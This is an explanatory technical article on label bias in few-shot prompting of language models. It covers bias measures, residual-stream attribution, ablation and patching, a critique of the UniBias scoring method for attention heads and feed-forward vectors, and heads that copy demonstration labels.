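# Locating the attention heads and feed-forward vectors behind label bias in in-context learning

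## Label bias in few-shot prompting, and the parts of a transformer that could cause it

In-context learning is a way of getting a language model to do a task by putting solved examples, called demonstrations, in its prompt, without changing its weights. In a classification task, each demonstration is a text with its label, and the demonstrations are followed by an unlabeled text, called the query. The word or letter that stands for a class, such as "Positive" or "A", is called a label word. The model's answer is the label word to which it gives the highest probability of coming next.

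Models often favour one label word whatever the query contains, a tendency called label bias. This is separate from prejudice about gender or ethnicity. Early research on label bias studied the model's outputs. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) then searched inside the model for individual attention heads and feed-forward vectors that push it towards one label.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of label bias in OpenAI's GPT-3. The prompt has two film reviews as demonstrations, "Subpar acting." labeled Negative and "Beautiful film." labeled Positive, followed by the string "N/A" in place of a third review. Because "N/A" expresses no opinion, an unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 gave 61.8% to Positive. When a real review replaces "N/A", its evidence is added to this bias, so the model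 can still label a mildly negative review Positive.

Label bias can greatly reduce accuracy even when the model's scores separate the two classes quite well. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave most inputs a high probability of Positive, so the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 68% classified 94% of the reviews correctly. Reordering the demonstrations can also change accuracy. With four demonstrations, it could move the accuracy of a smaller, 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

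### Definition and types

The model answers a query x with the label word y that has the highest p(y | x, C), where C is everything that precedes x in the prompt. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) defines label bias as a tendency of this probability to favour certain label words regardless of x.

With two labels it helps to work with the margin, the log-probability of one label minus that of the other, in natural-log units (nats):

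$$m(x, C) = \log p(\text{Positive} \mid x, C) - \log p(\text{Negative} \mid x, C) = b(C) + e(x, C)$$

Here b(C) is the average margin over a set of queries drawn equally from both classes, and e(x, C) is how far query x's margin is above or below that average. Label bias is a nonzero b(C). The 61.8% for "N/A" corresponds to a margin of 0.48 nats, and moving the cut-off to 68% is equivalent to subtracting about 0.75 nats from every margin.

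The split is not exact. If the positive reviews in a dataset are more emphatic than the negative ones, the average margin will be above zero even in a model with no fixed preference. An empty query such as "N/A" avoids this problem, but *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that "N/A" itself biases GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, toward the positive label on sentiment tasks. Some of the 61.8% may therefore come from the "N/A" query itself.

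Zhao and colleagues named three kinds of bias (majority, recency and common token), and Fei and colleagues regrouped them and added the effect of the task's subject matter. Together with a preference that turns up in multiple-choice tests, the types are these:

- Vanilla label bias, or common token bias, is a preference for a label word that is present without any demonstrations. On a balanced set of texts with 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across the topics, the frequency of a label word on the web correlated with how often the model chose it (r = 0.67).
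- Recency bias is a preference for the label of the last demonstration. After three positive reviews and one final negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered Negative nearly 90% of the time.
- Majority label bias is a preference for the label that appears most often among the demonstrations. A similar habit of repetition shows in fact retrieval: 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, while a repeat was correct in only 24.7% of cases.
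- Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the task. Fei and colleagues gave GPT-J random English words in a hate-speech task and saw no preference. With random words from the task's own tweets, the probabilities became 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral".
- Selection bias is a preference for an option letter or an option position in multiple-choice questions. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) credits Zheng and colleagues with tracing it to a preference for certain tokens as such.

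Domain-label bias fits the definition only loosely, because it depends on the words in x. It does not depend on the class of x, however, so it shifts the model's predictions in much the same way for a hateful tweet and a harmless one from the same dataset. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds to the list of biases by addressing labels of several tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). Earlier corrections used only the first token of these labels, such as "Ab" for "Abbreviation".

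The types of bias also do not simply add together. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studies language models that grade other systems' answers after seeing a few graded examples. These judges were already lenient. Examples skewed towards acceptance made them accept many more answers, while an equal skew towards rejection had little effect and left them close to the human consensus.

### Measuring the bias from the outputs

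Most early work judged label bias indirectly, by how much accuracy rose after a correction. But models with the same accuracy can differ in label bias. Suppose a test has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. One model gets 75 of each right, and another gets all the positive ones and half of the negative ones right. Both score 75%, but only the second is biased towards the positive label.

Reif and Schwartz therefore propose two direct measures. The first, the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy, takes the accuracy on each class, measures how far these accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and divides by the overall accuracy:

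$$RSD = \frac{1}{acc}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|}(acc_i - acc)^2}$$

It is 0 for the first model above and 0.33 for the second.

The other measure, BiasScore, uses the probabilities. It averages the model's output probabilities over held-out queries of each true class, averages those results across the classes so that an uneven sample does no harm, and takes the distance from an even split:

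$$BiasScore = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in Y}\left|\hat{p}(y) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\right|$$

BiasScore and RSD can each detect bias that the other misses. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every query has a BiasScore of only 0.05, but its RSD is 1 because it never answers "no". Conversely, the average probabilities can favour one label while the class accuracies are equal, in which case the bias may cause errors only on harder queries. RSD also rises when one class is harder to recognise, so a high RSD does not always indicate label bias.

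Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to ten models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With two demonstrations or none, every model had an RSD of at least 0.6, and models without instruction tuning (further training on following instructions) had an RSD of around 0.9. Eight demonstrations lowered RSD to about 0.4, and adding more hardly helped. Instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore, so the tuned models were right on more of the classes, but their average probabilities were further from an even split.

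On 197 two-label tasks with eight demonstrations, they found that an uneven mix of labels made little difference until one label had at most one demonstration. This appears to conflict with the strong majority label bias that Zhao and colleagues saw from milder imbalance, but that earlier result came from an older model on one sentiment dataset. An average over many tasks can also hide a few where the effect is strong.

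The choice of demonstrations mattered much more. Reif and Schwartz gave the base Llama-2 7B five different sets of eight demonstrations for each task. The average RSD was 0.35 with the least biased set for each task and 1.10 with the most biased. So b(C) does depend on C, and whatever produces it inside the model must respond at least partly to the prompt.

### How the model adds up a label score

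The models are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. Each token starts as a vector of numbers, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each made of an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. Each sublayer computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector.

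*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its opposite. In few-shot prompting, the model predicts the label word from the final value of the stream at the last position in the prompt.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side, and its output is the sum of theirs. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much weight the current position gives to each earlier one. (A head's "query" is a vector and has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt.) The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those positions and how it writes the result. For the last position n, a head adds

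$$\sum_{j \le n} a_{n,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where x_j is the residual stream at position j as the layer receives it and a_{n,j} is the attention weight, with the weights summing to 1. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads and what it writes are separable. That suggests a route for recency bias: a head that puts most of its weight on the last demonstration, whatever the query, and writes something that raises the score of that demonstration's label.

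A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It has two weight matrices, and its output is again a sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Each key vector k_i comes from the first matrix and detects some pattern in the stream. The function f turns the result into a coefficient m_i, which sets how much of the value vector v_i the layer adds. The value vectors are rows of the second matrix and do not change after training; they are the "feed-forward vectors" of the bias literature. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, showed that many value vectors raise the scores of words that share a recognisable theme. If a value vector raises the score of "Positive" relative to "Negative" and has about the same coefficient on every query, it adds a roughly constant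 bias towards "Positive", which is what b(C) describes.

Heads and single feed-forward units remain the standard pieces for this kind of analysis; *Weight Patching* (2026) uses the same two.

At the end, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score, or logit, per token. Call the starting vector and everything that the heads and feed-forward vectors added at the last position the components c. The score of label y is then

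$$z_y = \frac{1}{s}\sum_c c \cdot u_y$$

where u_y is the unembedding column for y, with the learned weights of the final normalisation multiplied in. The scale s is the root mean square of the whole summed stream. This is the version in Llama-2; older models also subtract the mean, which leaves the sum intact. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, an identity that *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses to justify working with logit differences. So the margin, too, is a sum of one contribution per component.

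In an invented example, the stream starts at zero and has two dimensions, the first for "Positive" and the second for "Negative". The query is a negative review, and the last demonstration was a positive one. Head A copies the last demonstration's label and writes (3, −1). Feed-forward vector B has the value vector (1, 0.5) and a coefficient of 2, so it adds (2, 1). Head C reads the query's content and writes (−1, 2). The total is (4, 2), and s is √10, or about 3.16.

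| Component | Adds to the stream | Score for "Positive" | Score for "Negative" | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, −1) | 0.95 | −0.32 | +1.26 |
| Feed-forward vector B | (2, 1) | 0.63 | 0.32 | +0.32 |
| Head C | (−1, 2) | −0.32 | 0.63 | −0.95 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 1.26 | 0.63 | +0.63 |

The margin of 0.63 gives "Positive" a probability of 65%, so the answer is wrong even though head C worked correctly. If the query is a positive review instead, head C writes (2, −1), the total becomes (7, −1), s becomes 5, and the margin rises to 1.6.

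Head A wrote the same vector both times, but its contribution fell from 1.26 to 0.80 because the scale had grown. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) point out this complication in *Summing Up the Facts*. In real models, the size of the whole stream varies slightly from prompt to prompt, so a component's contribution can change a little even if the component doesn't.

### Four ways of looking inside

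The logit lens takes the residual stream partway through the model and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional score for every word in the vocabulary, including the label words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions in some models.

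Direct logit attribution does the same for a single component's output, as in the last column of the table above. Because a head's output is a sum over positions, Chughtai and colleagues also split a head's contribution by the tokens it came from. The same split could show how much of a head's contribution comes from the last demonstration. Direct logit attribution counts only the direct path to the output, so it misses any effect a component has by changing the input to later layers.

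Masking, or ablation, replaces a component's output and runs the rest of the model again. In the example, zero-ablating head A lowers the margin for the negative review to −0.89, which makes the answer correct. Attribution alone would have given −0.63, because it holds the scale fixed. The positive review still has a margin of 1.41, so the average over the two queries falls from 1.12 to 0.26. Vector B accounts for the remaining 0.26.

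Mean-ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled than zero-ablation, because an output of zero has no special meaning for the model. For label bias, the average has to include prompts in which the last label differs. Head A writes the same vector for both queries, so replacing its output with the average over those two alone would change nothing.

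In activation patching, a researcher runs a source prompt and saves its activations, runs a second prompt as the baseline, and then reruns the second prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. *PatchLens* (2026) contrasts this with the logit lens, which reads the internal state without changing it. To study recency bias, the two prompts could contain the same demonstrations in opposite orders. If they differed only in the query, a head like A would again look irrelevant, because patching can reveal only what differs between the two runs.

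Researchers often score a patch by dividing the change it causes in logit difference by the full gap between the two prompts, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means the patch carries over the whole difference. Copying an activation from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use simple logic gates to show how the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the bias, overwriting one leaves the bias in place, while copying either one into the neutral prompt creates it.

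The choice of the second prompt can also change the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts and made the second prompt either by adding random noise to the key words or by swapping them for similar ones. Adding noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. They recommend swapping because it keeps the model on the kind of text it normally handles.

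## A scoring method for finding biased heads and feed-forward vectors

Masking or patching a component shows what it does, but a researcher first has to choose which component to test. Llama-2 7B, the main model in the UniBias experiments, has 1,024 attention heads and about 350,000 feed-forward vectors. Masking them one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of runs per query.

UniBias makes a shortlist with less computation. It runs the model as usual on a small set of queries, scores each component by what it adds to the residual stream, and flags the components that pass three tests. Masking all the flagged components raised average accuracy by about three percentage points on the Llama-2 models. Zhou and colleagues call a component biased if it pushes towards the same label whatever the query contains. In terms of the margin, they look for contributions to b(C) that stay the same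 as x changes.

### Turning each component into label logits

The method starts from one fixed prompt, with one demonstration per class by default. It places p unlabeled queries from the task after the demonstrations, one at a time, and records the model's internal activations.

For a feed-forward vector v, the label logits are

$$g = v\,E\,L^{\top}$$

where E is the unembedding matrix and L picks out the columns for the label words. The result has one number per label. L uses only the first token of each label, so in AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, "technology" stands for the whole label "technology & science".

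Since v is fixed, g is the same for every query. Only the coefficient m_k changes, so v adds m_k g to the label scores on query k.

A head has no fixed output vector, because what it writes depends on what it reads. UniBias therefore takes the head's actual output h on each query, at the last position before the label word:

$$a^{(k)} = h^{(k)} E\,L^{\top}$$

Zhou and colleagues chose this position because it feeds most directly into the prediction. The score leaves out anything the head does at earlier positions, such as preparing information at a demonstration's label word for later heads to use.

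Both formulas also leave out the final normalisation. On a given query, the normalisation scales all components by the same factor, so omitting that factor does not change their order. But it also multiplies each dimension by its own learned weight, and without these weights a component's label logits can differ from its real contribution to the output.

### The three tests

With c labels, a feed-forward vector counts as biased if it meets three conditions, each with its own threshold τ:

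$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} g_j > \tau_1 \qquad\quad \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\left(g_j - \bar{g}\right) > \tau_2 \qquad\quad \frac{\sigma(m)}{\mu(m)} < \tau_3$$

The first is the relatedness criterion, where a high sum is meant to show that the vector is related to the label words. The second is the bias criterion, which should be high when the vector favours some labels over others; ḡ is the average of the label logits. The third, the low variance criterion, uses the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the coefficients across the p queries divided by their mean. Zhou and colleagues call this criterion the key one, because a vector whose coefficient barely changes between queries cannot depend on their content.

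The second formula cannot work as printed. Deviations from an average always add up to zero: for label logits of 1.2 and 0.4 the average is 0.8, and the deviations are +0.4 and −0.4. Every component would score zero, so the test would pass all of them or none, depending on the sign of the threshold. The published conference version by Zhou and colleagues has the same formula and uses the same function again to choose the thresholds, where every candidate would tie. Their program presumably computes some measure of spread instead. They describe the score as the deviation of each label's average from the overall average, which fits the mean absolute deviation:

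$$B(g) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\left|g_j - \bar{g}\right|$$

Descriptions in other sources do not settle the question. The slides by Zhou and colleagues describe the criteria only in words. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which uses UniBias as a baseline, describes the second criterion as imbalance across labels and gives no formula either.

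The choice of spread measure makes no real difference with two labels, because the usual measures all grow in proportion to the gap between the two logits. With four answer options, the choice can change which vector ranks as more biased. Suppose one vector has label logits (1, 0, 0, 0) and another has (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0). The second is more biased by mean absolute deviation (0.40 against 0.375), but the first is more biased by standard deviation (0.43 against 0.40).

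Small choices like this can change the result a great deal. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a similar scoring method for finding heads linked to social prejudice. One step of that method can be read as taking the reference from either the final layer or the matching layer. Of the ten heads selected under each reading, only two or three were the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a two-label task has the label words "positive" and "negative", and a feed-forward vector has label logits (1.2, 0.4). The thresholds in this example are 1 for the sum, 0.2 for the spread and 0.1 for the CV. The logits sum to 1.6 and their spread, measured by mean absolute deviation, is 0.4, so the vector passes the first two tests before the model processes any query.

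On four queries, the coefficients are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. Their mean is 2.0 and their standard deviation is 0.071, which gives a CV of 0.035. UniBias flags the vector. Before the final rescaling, it adds between 1.52 and 1.68 to the gap between the two label scores on every query, in favour of "positive".

If the same vector instead had the coefficients 0.1, 3.9, 0.2 and 3.8, the mean would still be 2.0, but the standard deviation would be 1.85 and the CV 0.93, so UniBias would not flag it. If the second and fourth queries were the positive reviews, the vector would help distinguish them, because it would add about 3.1 to the gap on each of those two and only about 0.1 on each of the others.

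### The same tests for heads

For heads, the first two tests are the same except that UniBias computes them from a on each query and averages over the queries. This step is also ambiguous, because the printed formula averages the spreads, while the accompanying explanation refers to the average logit for each label, which suggests taking the spread of the average output. The results can differ, for example for a head that labels reviews correctly by writing (3, −1) for positive ones and (−1, 3) for negative ones. Each output has a spread of 2, so the average spread is 2, but on a balanced set the average output is (1, 1), which has a spread of 0. Under the printed formula (with absolute values added), only the low variance test keeps this head from being listed as biased.

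That test is a weighted sum of one CV per label:

$$\sum_{j} w_j \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\mu_j}{\sum_i \mu_i}$$

Here μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of the head's logit for label j across the queries. (The printed weight has an extra summation sign in the numerator, which would make every weight equal to 1.) With these weights, each μ_j cancels, and the test becomes simpler than it looks:

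$$\frac{\sum_j \sigma_j}{\sum_j \mu_j} < \tau_3$$

For the head that labels reviews correctly, this is (2 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 2, far too high for a flag.

The denominator is also the head's relatedness score, so if the relatedness threshold is positive, every head that passes the first test has a positive denominator in the third. A positive denominator is not guaranteed for feed-forward vectors, because their relatedness score uses g and their CV uses m.

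### Choosing the thresholds

The tests need six thresholds, three for vectors and three for heads, and UniBias sets them by grid search, which means trying every combination from a list of candidate values. For each combination t, it masks the components that pass, runs the model on a support set of 20 training samples per class, and averages the model's label logits over those samples. Calling this average P(t), it chooses

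$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t} B\big(P(t)\big)$$

which is the combination that leaves the labels most evenly scored. With two labels and the mean absolute deviation, B(P(t)) is exactly half the size of the average margin. So the search looks for the set of components whose removal brings b(C) closest to zero.

In an invented example, the unmasked model gives average logits of 6.0 for "positive" and 5.0 for "negative". Masking one set of components changes them to 5.4 and 5.2, and masking another changes them to 4.6 and 5.1. The search picks the first set because it leaves the smaller gap between the two labels, 0.2 rather than 0.5. The choice doesn't depend on accuracy, so the search would pick the first set even if masking the second led to more correct answers.

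The search uses the labels of the support samples only to balance the classes. If 30 of 40 reviews were positive, a good model ought to have a higher average for "positive", and forcing the averages to be equal would remove useful components. For datasets that are already balanced, Zhou and colleagues found that about 40 unlabelled samples per class worked about as well. When they varied the labelled support set from 5 to 50 samples per class, performance levelled off at 20.

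On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences marked positive or negative, 80 combinations of thresholds for the feed-forward vectors produced only four different sets of vectors. Moving a threshold changes the set only when it crosses a component's score, so neighbouring values often give the same set. With 40 support samples, testing the four sets takes 160 runs of the model, while testing all 80 combinations would take 3,200.

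The small number of sets is mildly reassuring because it means the exact thresholds matter little. But this result covers only one dataset, and the number of sets doesn't show how much the four differ from one another. The search also selects for balanced outputs, so balanced outputs on the support set are weak evidence that the masked components caused the imbalance. Removing a component unrelated to the original bias can also even out the averages if the removal happens to shift the outputs in the right direction.

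### Where the scores go wrong

The table applies the same illustrative thresholds to six invented vectors. The second-to-last column shows the average amount each vector adds to the gap between "positive" and "negative" before the final rescaling.

| Vector | Label logits | Coefficients on four queries | Sum | Spread | CV | Average push towards "positive" | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
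| Steady | (1.2, 0.4) | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.035 | +1.6 | Yes |
| Variable | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.1, 3.9, 0.2, 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.93 | +1.6 | No |
| Suppressing | (−0.4, −1.2) | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 | 0.035 | +1.6 | No |
| Sign-flipped | (−1.2, −0.4) | −2.0, −2.1, −1.9, −2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 | −0.035 | +1.6 | No |
| Variable, negative | (1.2, 0.4) | −0.1, −3.9, −0.2, −3.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.93 | −1.6 | Yes |
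| Faint | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.0020, 0.0021, 0.0019, 0.0020 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.035 | +0.0016 | Yes |

**Relatedness.** The suppressing vector is the steady vector with 1.6 subtracted from both label logits. The subtraction leaves the margin unchanged but lowers the sum from 1.6 to −1.6, so the vector fails the test. UniBias therefore tends to miss components that cause a bias by lowering one label's logit. It also misses a vector with label logits (2, −2), which separates the labels strongly but has a sum of zero.

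The more basic problem behind this is that two models that behave identically could have different lists of biased components. Adding the same vector w to every column of the unembedding matrix shifts all the logits by the same amount, which leaves every output probability unchanged but changes each component's label logits by v · w. The low variance test for heads has the same weakness. A head with means of (1, 1) and standard deviations of (2, 2) scores 2, but adding 10 to both logits on every query reduces its score to 4/22, or 0.18.

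The sum is still a reasonable rough filter, since a vector that promotes both "positive" and "negative" is probably related to sentiment. In a separate analysis of vanilla label bias, Zhou and colleagues instead kept the vectors that ranked label words among their top ten in the vocabulary. Adding a constant to all the logits does not affect this ranking, but the filter would still miss vectors that push a label word down.

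**Negative coefficients.** The formula m = f(x · k) has one key vector per coefficient, but the gated layers in Llama-2 use two:

$$m = \text{Swish}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate}})\,(x \cdot w_{\text{in}})$$

Swish is a smooth function that is close to its input for large positive values, close to zero for large negative ones, and slightly below zero in between. The second factor can have either sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the coefficient is strongly negative when the gate is open and x points away from w_in. So the same vector can be added to the residual stream on one query and subtracted from it on another. Llama-2 7B is one of the twelve models they studied.

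When the mean is negative, the CV is also negative and therefore below any positive threshold. This is why the "variable, negative" vector passes, although its coefficients vary as much as those of the variable vector. It pushes towards "negative" while its label logits favour "positive".

Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the signs of both w_in and the output vector leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. The steady and sign-flipped vectors in the table could be the same neuron written in these two ways. Both add the same thing to the stream on every query, but UniBias flags only one.

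When the mean is close to zero, small changes in the coefficients can change the CV greatly. Coefficients of 0.11, −0.09, 0.10 and −0.10 have a mean of 0.005 and a CV of 20, so the vector fails the test. Lowering each coefficient by 0.01 changes the CV to −20, so the vector passes.

The older models in the UniBias experiments, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, have no gates, but their activation function, GELU, also dips slightly below zero. A feed-forward vector that is nearly inactive on every query can therefore have a negative mean in these models too. Treating these small negative values as noise would be risky. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to the activation function, in a particular group of neurons, sharply reduced performance on grammar tests and hurt other tasks less.

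Summary statistics cause a similar problem in research on neurons that specialise in one language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an existing method, which relies on how often a neuron's activation is above zero, can overlook neurons whose activations are positive for most languages and negative for the target one.

Neither g nor the CV depends on the overall size of the coefficients, since multiplying them all by 0.001 scales their mean and standard deviation equally. The faint vector therefore gets the same scores as the steady vector, even though it has a thousandth of the effect. As a result, the list of feed-forward vectors can include many that hardly affect the output. Heads are less exposed to this problem because their scores are based on their outputs.

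With two labels, one could fix the sign and size problems fairly simply by scoring each vector on its direct contribution to the gap, m_k(g₁ − g₂), and looking at the mean and standard deviation separately. The steady, suppressing and sign-flipped vectors would then all have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The faint one would no longer be selected, and adding a constant to both label logits would not change the scores.

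**Low variance.** Even with that change, the variable vector would be a difficult case. It adds 1.6 to the gap on average, the same as the steady vector, so it contributes equally to b(C). But if its coefficient is high on positive reviews and low on negative ones, it also carries information needed to classify the reviews. Masking it would remove both the bias and that information, while subtracting a constant 1.6 from the gap would remove only the bias.

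The low variance test suits a method that can only mask components, because it selects components that can be masked without losing much information about the query. It does not identify every component responsible for the bias. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) draws a related distinction for a score based on how much a head's attention pattern varies between inputs. That score measures how closely an average pattern reproduces the head's actual patterns, not how important the head is to the model.

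A coefficient's variance also depends on the choice of queries. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) found that the gate weights of one neuron in Google's Gemma-2 2B respond to several unrelated things, including words for time, negation and terms from interface programming. Such a neuron's coefficient could be steady on one kind of text and vary widely on another, so a neuron flagged using 40 film reviews may behave differently on other text.

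### Why a head that copies the last label looks constant

A head can pass the low-variance test and still respond strongly to the prompt. One such head, like head A in the earlier invented example, copies the last demonstration's label. It writes (3, −1) if that label is "positive" and (−1, 3) if it is "negative".

UniBias keeps the demonstrations fixed and changes only the query. If the prompt ends with a positive demonstration, the head writes (3, −1) on every query. Its sum is 2, its spread is 2 and its variation is zero, so UniBias flags it. If the prompt ends with a negative demonstration, the head writes (−1, 3) on every query. UniBias flags it again with the same scores, although the head now favors the other label.

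If the researcher instead pools equal numbers of queries from both orders, the head's average output is (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 2 for each label. The low variance score rises to 2, and the head is no longer flagged. In the pooled data, it has the same scores as the earlier head that labels every review correctly. Both write (3, −1) half the time and (−1, 3) the other half, so the researcher can distinguish them only by comparing their outputs with each query's true label.

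Layer 16, head 29 of Llama-2 7B is an example of a biased head. With one positive and one negative review as demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues found that it attended more to the last one whatever the query's true label was, even when they reversed the order. Head 19 in the same layer tended to attend more to the demonstration whose label matched the query's. Because its attention changed with the query, their method did not count it as biased.

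Flagging head 29 is correct by the method's own definition, because Zhou and colleagues identify biased components separately for each prompt, and within one prompt the head's output does add to b(C). But the flag applies to the head only in combination with a particular set of demonstrations. A head that promotes "positive" in every prompt gets the same flag, although it would produce a vanilla label bias, whereas head 29 produces a recency bias. Reversing the demonstrations distinguishes the two, because it changes the direction of a copying head's push but not that of a head with a fixed preference.

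## Attention heads that favour the last or the most frequent label

A head that copies labels reads from the label words of the demonstrations and writes the result at the answer position. Take a task with the labels "foo" and "bar". Leaving out the final rescaling, the head adds this much to the margin in favour of "foo":

$$A_{\text{foo}}\,w_{\text{foo}} + A_{\text{bar}}\,w_{\text{bar}}$$

Here A_foo is the head's total attention weight on the "foo" label words, and w_foo is the amount each unit of that attention adds to the margin. The query and key matrices determine the attention weights, while the value and output matrices determine w_foo and w_bar. If the head copies both labels equally well, w_foo is positive and w_bar = −w_foo, so the head pushes the margin towards whichever label gets more attention.

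An attention head can bias the prediction by attending to a label for reasons unrelated to the query, or by copying one label more strongly than the other.

### Two heads in one layer

Head 29 in layer 16 of Llama-2 7B (16.29) has biased attention. It favours the last demonstration, whichever order the demonstrations are in. Zhou and colleagues compared it with head 16.19, which tends to favour the demonstration with the query's label. They used 40 queries from SST-2, half of them positive, and counted only the attention on the label words, because earlier research had found that these words collect the information from their demonstrations.

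The label logits of head 16.29 were biased in the same direction as its attention. Head 16.19 attended nearly equally to the two demonstrations on average, but choosing the label that received more of its attention on each query would classify 35 of the 40 queries (87.5%) correctly. This is about the accuracy of the whole model on SST-2 with one demonstration per class.

The sample is small, but head 16.19's score is unlikely to be luck. A head that guessed at random would get 35 out of 40 right less than once in a million tries, so even the best of 1,024 such heads would almost never reach that score. Head 16.19's accuracy on new reviews is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 74% to 95%, and Zhou and colleagues chose the head as an illustration, which tends to inflate the score. The comparison also covers only what the two heads attend to and write, and does not test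 how much of the model's recency bias disappears when head 16.29 alone is masked.

### Twelve heads that carry "foo" and "bar"

Yu and Ananiadou (2024) disabled attention heads in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* They began with a toy prompt for GPT2-large that labelled "love" and "like" as "bar", labelled "eight" and "two" as "foo", and gave "one" as the query. The model answered "foo".

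They then used the unembedding matrix to read one head's vectors as words. The value vectors, which hold what the head would copy, gave words like "BAR" and "Bars" at the "bar" positions, and "foo" and "Foo" at the "foo" positions. The key vector at the label of "love" gave "kisses", "charms" and "happiness", and the one for "two" gave "three", "twelve" and "sixteen". The keys therefore seemed to hold each demonstration's content, and the values its label. The keys for "like" and "eight" gave much less coherent lists, so the example is only suggestive.

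The main experiments used GPT-J and the original Llama-7B on five datasets covering financial news, general news, Amazon reviews, hate speech and film reviews. "Foo" and "bar" replaced the real labels, so the models had to learn from the prompt what each label meant. Each prompt had two demonstrations per label, and there were 1,000 prompts per dataset.

Yu and Ananiadou ranked the heads in two ways. They set each deep-layer head's parameters to zero and measured the fall in accuracy. They also computed how much each head's output raises the log-probability of the predicted label b:

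$$S = \log p(b \mid x + o) - \log p(b \mid x)$$

Here x is the residual stream entering the head's layer, o is the head's output, and the probabilities come from applying the unembedding matrix directly. Zeroing a head also measures its effects through later layers, while S measures only the effect of what the head writes directly. In each model, six heads that support "foo" and six that support "bar" ranked in the top ten by both measures. These twelve are about 1% of the heads in Llama-7B and 3% in GPT-J. A head that works mainly by preparing information for later heads would not be among them.

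Disabling them changed accuracy as follows. The last column is the average of the two before it, which is the accuracy on an even mix of both kinds of prompt.

| Model | Heads disabled | Accuracy when "foo" is correct | Accuracy when "bar" is correct | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 86.0% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| Llama-7B | Six "foo" heads | 0.01% | 99.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama-7B | Six "bar" heads | 99.3% | 35.4% | 67.4% |
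| GPT-J | None | 81.4% | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-J | Six "foo" heads | 10.6% | 99.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-J | Six "bar" heads | 98.9% | 51.4% | 75.2% |

The paper's main result is that disabling the six heads for the correct label lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. The 24.4% is an average over four cases and does not include runs with all twelve heads disabled. Disabling the six heads for the wrong label instead raised accuracy to about 99%.

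Without its "foo" heads, Llama-7B answers "bar" almost every time, so its accuracy is about 50% when the two classes are equally common. This is a very strong label bias. In the earlier split of the margin, b(C) has moved so far towards "bar" that e(x, C) rarely changes the answer. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the model also lost its ability to tell the classes apart, because such a large shift in b(C) would hide that ability. Comparing the average margin for each class would show whether the model still has it.

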